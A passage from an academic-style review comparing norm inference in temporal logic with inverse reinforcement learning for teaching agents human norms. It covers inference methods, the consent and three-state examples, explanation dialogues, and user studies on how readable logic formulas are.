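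In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis also start from known formulas and learn their relative weights. Signal temporal logic describes continuous quantities such as distance and speed, and measures by how much a behaviour meets or misses a requirement. Their program ranks the requirements by how well the demonstrator met them, gives the best-met ones the most weight, and derives a reward function for a robot arm. The robot then practises, and the program updates the reward function as the robot improves.

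The program also subtracts a penalty for uneven results, to discourage the robot from neglecting one requirement for another. Scores of 3, 0 and 1 on three requirements have the same total as scores of 2, 1 and 1, but their pairwise differences add up to 6 rather than 2, so the second set is better. These weights don't have quite the same meaning as those of Kasenberg and Scheutz. A requirement that is easy to meet can get a high weight even if the demonstrator would readily give it up in a conflict.

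### Faster inference from demonstrations

Later researchers reduced the computation needed to infer formulas, often by searching a smaller set of them. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) considers only formulas that combine three kinds of condition: things that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually be done, and the order of the subtasks. The program starts with a prior probability for each formula and updates it with each demonstration. The resulting probability distribution over formulas also indicates how confident the apprentice should be.

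They avoid trivial formulas without simulating random behaviour, because each extra condition in a formula doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies it. Ten such demonstrations raise the odds of a formula with a correct extra condition over one without it by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. One demonstration that breaks the formula cancels the evidence of four that satisfy it.

In a simulated navigation task and a real task of setting a dinner table, the inferred formulas matched the true ones with over 90% similarity. The navigation runs took an average of 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. These times are not directly comparable with those for CleaningWorld, which is a different task. With one choice of prior, the program also inferred from 71 table-setting demonstrations that the fork must be placed before the spoon. People had used that order in all but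 four demonstrations, but only out of habit.

Shah and colleagues' method can learn many conditions at once, but it doesn't learn weights. It ignores the demonstrator's actions and the probabilities of outcomes, so an agent in SlimChance that tried at every step and failed would count as evidence against the norm it was trying to follow. The action-based score was designed to remove this weakness.

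*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) keeps the probabilities and adapts a method from IRL to estimate how likely each specification is, given the demonstrations. It uses a compact representation of the MDP to reduce the running time from exponential in episode length to polynomial.

Errors in the recorded behaviour remain a serious problem. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for faulty sensors by considering every sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most a few places. The learned formula must fit at least one sequence in each group, apart from a tolerated share of errors. Their method needs examples of both acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

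The program took between a fraction of a second and 73 seconds in each of ten tests, but did not recover the exact formula in any of them. In one example, the true rule was that air conditioning must come on one step after a room is both occupied and hot. In three of four versions of this test, the program reversed the implication and learned that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied. A controller could follow the learned rule without ever turning the air conditioning on.

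### Asking instead of watching

A learner that can ask questions has to guess much less. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a program that keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the answers so far. It finds a sequence of events that one formula on the list allows and another forbids, then asks a teacher whether that sequence is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. When the program checked every remaining alternative, it identified all 36 target formulas in every test run. It needed an average of 16.2 answers when any sequence was possible and 12.5 in simulated environments, including an initial sample of about ten.

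The longest targets had seven symbols and took about eight seconds, even though the program generated up to 5.1 million candidates. Raising the size limit by one symbol increased the time to 70 seconds in one run. The teacher was a program that always answered correctly, and the environments were deterministic. The method works with finite sequences and yes-or-no judgements, so it does not estimate weights.

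Questions of this kind could distinguish the norms that the apprentice confused in CleaningWorld. Suppose the teacher sees a robot that waits an hour beside a pile of dirt and then vacuums it. A teacher whose norm is "keep vacuuming until the room is clean" would reject this behaviour, while one whose norm is "always eventually clean" would accept it. The demonstrator never showed the apprentice such a case because it had no reason to wait.

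Even a learner that asks questions cannot detect some differences between formulas. In a taxi simulation, Roy and Huang's program could not distinguish "deliver the passenger" from "pick up the passenger and then deliver them", because no taxi can deliver a passenger it has not picked up. They prove that their method finds the right formula up to such differences, provided the target formula is within the size limit and the search for distinguishing sequences is complete. These differences are harmless in that environment but could matter if the robot moved to another one.

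Language models make it possible to start from text instead of behaviour. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) uses them to translate written software requirements into LTL, and *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with symbolic reasoning for the same kind of task. This approach suits norms that people can state, but it does not replace learning from behaviour when people follow a norm they cannot put into words.

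The two routes can also work together. Roy and Huang let the teacher add a hint in ordinary language, for example that every pickup must lead to a delivery, and suggest that a language model could translate it into a formula. They tested the hints but not the translation. Correct hints reduced the number of answers needed by up to 16%. When the program used incorrect hints to rule out formulas, it identified the target in only 54% to 74% of runs. When it used them only to decide which formulas to compare first, they did not prevent it from identifying the target, so this would be the safer use for a translation that may contain mistakes.

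## How the approach compares with learning a reward function

In 2016, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggested that machines could learn human values through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) objected mainly that people cannot easily inspect or correct a learned reward function, and that a reward that depends only on the present cannot express norms that depend on earlier events.

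### Behaviour without reasons

The first objection is that a learned reward function contains no reason or rule that a machine could cite or an instructor could change. When people judge each other's actions, they ask what someone intended, what reasons they had, which norm they were following and what they would have done in other circumstances. A person standing in line can answer "I want a ticket" or "this is how a line works", while a learned reward function only predicts that the person will stand in line.

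Arnold and colleagues illustrate the problem of correction with an agent that has 50 dollars in a shop. A trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, and getting caught stealing carries a penalty of 100. Buying it therefore brings a net reward of 30, while stealing it brings an average of 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. If we ignore a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop, stealing is better whenever that chance is below 30%. An apprentice that applied IRL to this agent's behaviour would learn to shoplift.

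Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that any method that learns from observation has this problem. Norm inference could pick up a thief's rule just as easily. They argue that IRL makes the mistake harder to fix afterwards, for example by talking to the agent. An instructor could delete a bad formula, but only after reading it and noticing what is wrong.

### A choice that depends on the past

The second objection comes with a small example. A world has three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂. From s₀ and s₂, the only available action leads to s₁. At s₁ the agent has a choice between a₁, which leads to s₂, and a₂, which leads to s₀. Two norms apply:

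- After s₀, the agent must go to s₁ and then to s₂.
- After s₂, the agent must go to s₁ and then somewhere other than s₂.

An agent that starts in s₀ and obeys both norms alternates between a₁ and a₂ each time it reaches s₁. But any reward function on states, actions and next states has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state. An agent that always takes a₁ in s₁ is right on the first visit and wrong on every later one, and an agent that always takes a₂ there is wrong every time.

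Choosing at random reduces violations but cannot eliminate them. The agent breaks a norm whenever it makes the same choice twice in a row, so if it takes a₁ with probability p, its long-run error rate is p² + (1 − p)². This rate is lowest at p = ½, where it equals ½, and rises to 68% at p = 0.8. Half is therefore the minimum for a policy without memory, although Arnold and colleagues state that every such policy fails half the time.

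A constant reward would make all behaviour optimal, including the correct behaviour. A reward function can single out the correct behaviour only if the state includes whether the agent came from s₀ or s₂. Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting", where one state becomes two because the agent's history makes a moral difference. They argue that IRL itself provides no way to determine which states to split.

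Kasenberg and Scheutz's hybrid design still uses rewards, but only to choose between actions that satisfy the norms equally well. The planner for conflicting norms uses rewards in the same way.

### The consent task

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the second objection in 2018 with a simulated care robot. The robot should give care if and only if the person's last signal was consent. At each step, the person gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The state records the current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so there are six states.

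In each of 500 trials, a planner given the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. A standard IRL program inferred a reward function from them, and the resulting policy then controlled the robot for another 30 runs of 30 steps. In every trial, 30% to 70% of the robot's steps involved giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted.

Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to the missing history, since the state does not include the person's current preference. However, the robot can do this task without extra memory. After the first signal, it will always act correctly if it obeys each new signal and otherwise repeats its last action, which the state records.

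The IRL setup probably explains the errors better. The program assigned one reward to each of the six states. The next state depends on the robot's action and the person's random signal, but not on the current state. If giving care leads to a better next state on average, it does so from every state, so the best policy is always to give care. Otherwise, it is never to give care. Either policy ignores the person, so the robot would be wrong about half the time, with some variation by chance.

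A reward on state-action pairs could have produced the right behaviour, for example by giving one point for obeying a new signal or, when there is no new signal, for repeating the last action. The experiment therefore shows a limit of rewards on states alone. The three-state example is stronger evidence for the second objection, because it also rules out rewards on actions. The consent task would need memory too if attempts to give care sometimes failed, because the previous step would then no longer show what the robot had tried to do.

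### The "normative wager"

The consent task is one part of what Kasenberg and colleagues call a "normative wager". They ask how each learning method would do if the demonstrator follows a norm and if it pursues a reward, because an apprentice may not know which it is doing.

| Apprentice's method | Demonstrator pursues a reward | Demonstrator follows a norm |
|---|---|---|
| IRL | Assumed to work | Tested on the consent task, with errors in 30% to 70% of steps |
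| Norm inference | Tested in a grid, often close to the demonstrator's reward | Argued to work on the consent task "in principle" |

Kasenberg and Scheutz gave each cell of a 4×4 grid a random reward. The agent could move in four directions, but with probability 0.2 it slipped in one of the other three. In each of 50 trials, the apprentice watched 30 demonstrations by an agent that maximized reward, inferred norms about which cells to be in, and then followed them. Although the demonstrator had not been following any norms, in many cases the apprentice collected nearly as much reward as it did.

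Kasenberg and colleagues connect this result with the "intentional stance" of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that treating an object as if it had beliefs and desires can be a good way to predict its behaviour, even if it has none. They argue that an apprentice can likewise usefully treat a demonstrator as if it followed a norm. The grid may have been a favourable test, though, because when one cell has a much higher reward than the others, a formula as short as "always be in that cell" describes most of what the demonstrator is trying to do.

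The comparison is also uneven, because the two methods never ran on the same task. Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference on the consent task, and expected it to take a long time to find the 15-symbol norm. The search had already failed to find the vacuum robot's five-symbol norm, in a test where Kasenberg and Scheutz expected IRL to be faster. The wager thus favours norm inference only if the apprentice has enough time for the search.

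### Giving the reward a memory

An obvious reply to the second objection is to add the missing information to the state. If the state included the person's current preference, IRL could learn the consent norm easily. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that this requires one of three things:

- The designers could foresee which parts of the agent's history matter. But knowing this in advance is almost the same as knowing the norm.
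- The state could include the whole history. But the agent would then never be in the same state twice, so it could not generalize from what it had seen.
- The agent could learn what to remember along with the reward. Kasenberg and colleagues say that norm inference already does this, since the automaton for each formula stores exactly the history that the formula needs.

Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that other methods, such as neural networks with an internal memory, could fill the third role, although people would find those harder to interpret.

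Reward machines, another candidate, are finite-state machines that track events and provide a different reward function in each state. Two machine states would be enough for the three-state example, one rewarding a₁ after s₀ and the other rewarding a₂ after s₂. Scheutz and Little note in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that agents can learn reward machines. They add that these machines can represent a reward that depends on history if the relevant histories form a regular language, meaning a set of sequences that a finite-state machine can recognize.

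The second objection therefore applies to rewards that depend only on the present state and action, but not to rewards in general. The Tufts planner for conflicting norms itself minimizes a discounted sum of penalties, which is equivalent to maximizing a discounted sum of negative rewards, and its automata keep track of the relevant history. The approaches differ in how the agent learns what to remember and in whether people can understand the result.

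Another objection is that norm inference needs a list of propositions, such as "the person has just given consent", before it can start. Kasenberg and colleagues concede this, but point out that IRL also tends to need a list of features. Some IRL systems use deep learning to extract features from raw sensor data, and they suggest that a similar method might find propositions, perhaps with some loss of interpretability. This reply is in tension with their answer about memory, because if designers cannot foresee which history will matter, they may not foresee which propositions will matter either.

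### Faster learning from simpler norms

Scheutz and Little describe the laboratory's earlier temporal-logic methods as "only feasible in small domains". Their newer method learns much simpler norms. If the apprentice has seen only one action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats them as permitted and everything else as forbidden. It then learns the task by trial and error within these limits.

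They tested the method in a simulated supermarket, where the agent had to fetch a shopping basket. After 1,000 demonstrations, the apprentice had an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 states in which it had to act. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 practice episodes to perform well.

They also ran IRL on this task. It took about 50 hours but recovered a reward similar to the true one, with 1,000 points for reaching the basket and a penalty of 1 per step. The demonstrator's training also included a penalty of 50 for each norm violation, which they do not mention when describing the recovered reward. This supports their complaint that nothing can be learned about the norms from the reward.

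However, the new method loses some of the advantages of temporal logic. In the three-state example, the apprentice would see both a₁ and a₂ at s₁ and conclude that both are permitted there, so it could break the norms as often as an agent trained with IRL. Scheutz and Little report that their learner never violates a norm, but this can hold in general only if the norms do not depend on history.

A second algorithm compares demonstrations to find changes they share, and it does produce formulas with some order in time. From two shopping trips, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Only paying is clearly a social norm, and the rest could just be the ordinary way to shop. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the apprentice considers obligatory may only be the best one available.

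### Agents that explain their choices

The laboratory's work on explanation responds more directly to the first objection. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (2019), Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues enabled the shopping robot with the strict ban on shoplifting to answer questions in English about its behaviour. Its user wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one, so it buys the glasses. When someone asks why it did not leave with both items, it answers that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. If asked for details, it describes how it would have stolen the glasses.

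Kasenberg and colleagues set out the underlying algorithm in 2020. To answer "Why did you do X?", the program first checks that the robot did X and could have avoided it. It then adds "do not do X" as a norm that outranks all others and plans again. This gives the best alternative without X, and the program compares the norms broken in each case. The algorithm works only in deterministic worlds. Where chance plays a role, there is no single alternative to compare, and a robot might also have to explain a bad outcome that was due to bad luck.

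People can correct this agent as well as question it. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), users add and remove norms in ordinary language and ask what a hypothetical change would do. IRL lacks this kind of correction by dialogue, according to the 2017 critique.

The 2019 study of justifications also had 89 people rate transcripts of such conversations. One group read the full system's answers, another read vague answers such as "The alternative was impossible", and a third read almost word-for-word translations of the formulas. People who read the full system's answers reported understanding the robot's statements and how it made decisions better than either of the other groups did. They also trusted it more to obey norms than people who read the near-literal translations (p = 0.004), but the difference from the group that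 read vague answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.060).

These ratings measure whether people felt they understood the robot, not whether they could predict what it would do. All three versions used the same explanation algorithm, so the study does not show that the algorithm itself is useful, as Kasenberg and colleagues point out. The study also did not include an agent with a learned reward function. It does suggest that most people need a good translation to find a formula clear, but the program can translate only formulas that consist of "always" or "eventually" followed by a combination of plain facts. It cannot translate the consent norm, which has "until" inside "always".

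### How well people read temporal logic

Some people will have to read the formulas, if only to check the translations. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students who had taken lectures on linear temporal logic and researchers who had used it. When they translated formulas into English, the researchers made mistakes in 15% of answers and the students in 23% to 24%. Writing formulas was harder, with mistakes in 28% of the researchers' answers and 47% of the students'. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always".

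Many readers also misunderstood "until". In LTL, "φ until ψ" requires ψ to happen eventually. In the last round of the study, 9 of 11 students overlooked this in at least one translation.

The 2018 consent formula has this problem. It requires that once the person gives consent, the robot gives care until the person withdraws consent. Read strictly, this also requires the person to withdraw consent at some point. If the person never does, the robot violates the norm however well it behaves. The problem could not show up in the simulation, where the person always withdraws consent eventually, but it would matter for a patient who is happy with their care. A weaker version of "until", which does not require consent to be withdrawn, would fix it.

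Checking whether a set of rules will have the intended effect is harder still. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people rules, written in signal temporal logic, for a team in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that followed them would win, whether some plans could lose, or whether no plan could follow the rules at all. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50% on average.

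Participants were especially bad at noticing rules that allowed the team to lose. English text and tree diagrams did not significantly improve their accuracy, although many people preferred the text. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications as interpretable, and none had tested that claim on anyone but their authors.

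Better notation may make temporal logic easier to understand. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) includes a survey of 25 people with a background in science or engineering, who read instructions for a robot arm that sorts blocks. They answered faster and more accurately with a hierarchical form of temporal logic than with the standard one. However, the analysis left out people who did badly on the objective questions, so it gives little evidence about readers who struggle with logic.

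None of these studies asked people to read a reward function, so formulas may still be easier to understand. A table of numbers for hundreds of states would be hard to check, but "1,000 points for reaching the basket and minus 1 per step" is easier to understand than many formulas. The argument that norms are more interpretable is strongest for short formulas and for agents that can explain them, and weaker for long formulas inferred by a program.

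### The spirit of a norm

Even a formula that a reader understands perfectly may miss the point of the norm. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that rigid interpretation often fails to capture the spirit of a norm. Their criticism is mainly of reinforcement learning and other methods that rely on data alone, but fixed formulas have the same difficulty. Suppose a patient tells the care robot to stop and collapses an hour later. The consent formula forbids the robot to help, because the patient's last signal was a refusal.

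Arnold and Scheutz conclude that agents need to combine learning from data with common-sense inference. More demonstrations would help the robot only if they included an emergency. With an explicit norm, someone can at least see that it has no exception for emergencies and add one before a patient collapses.
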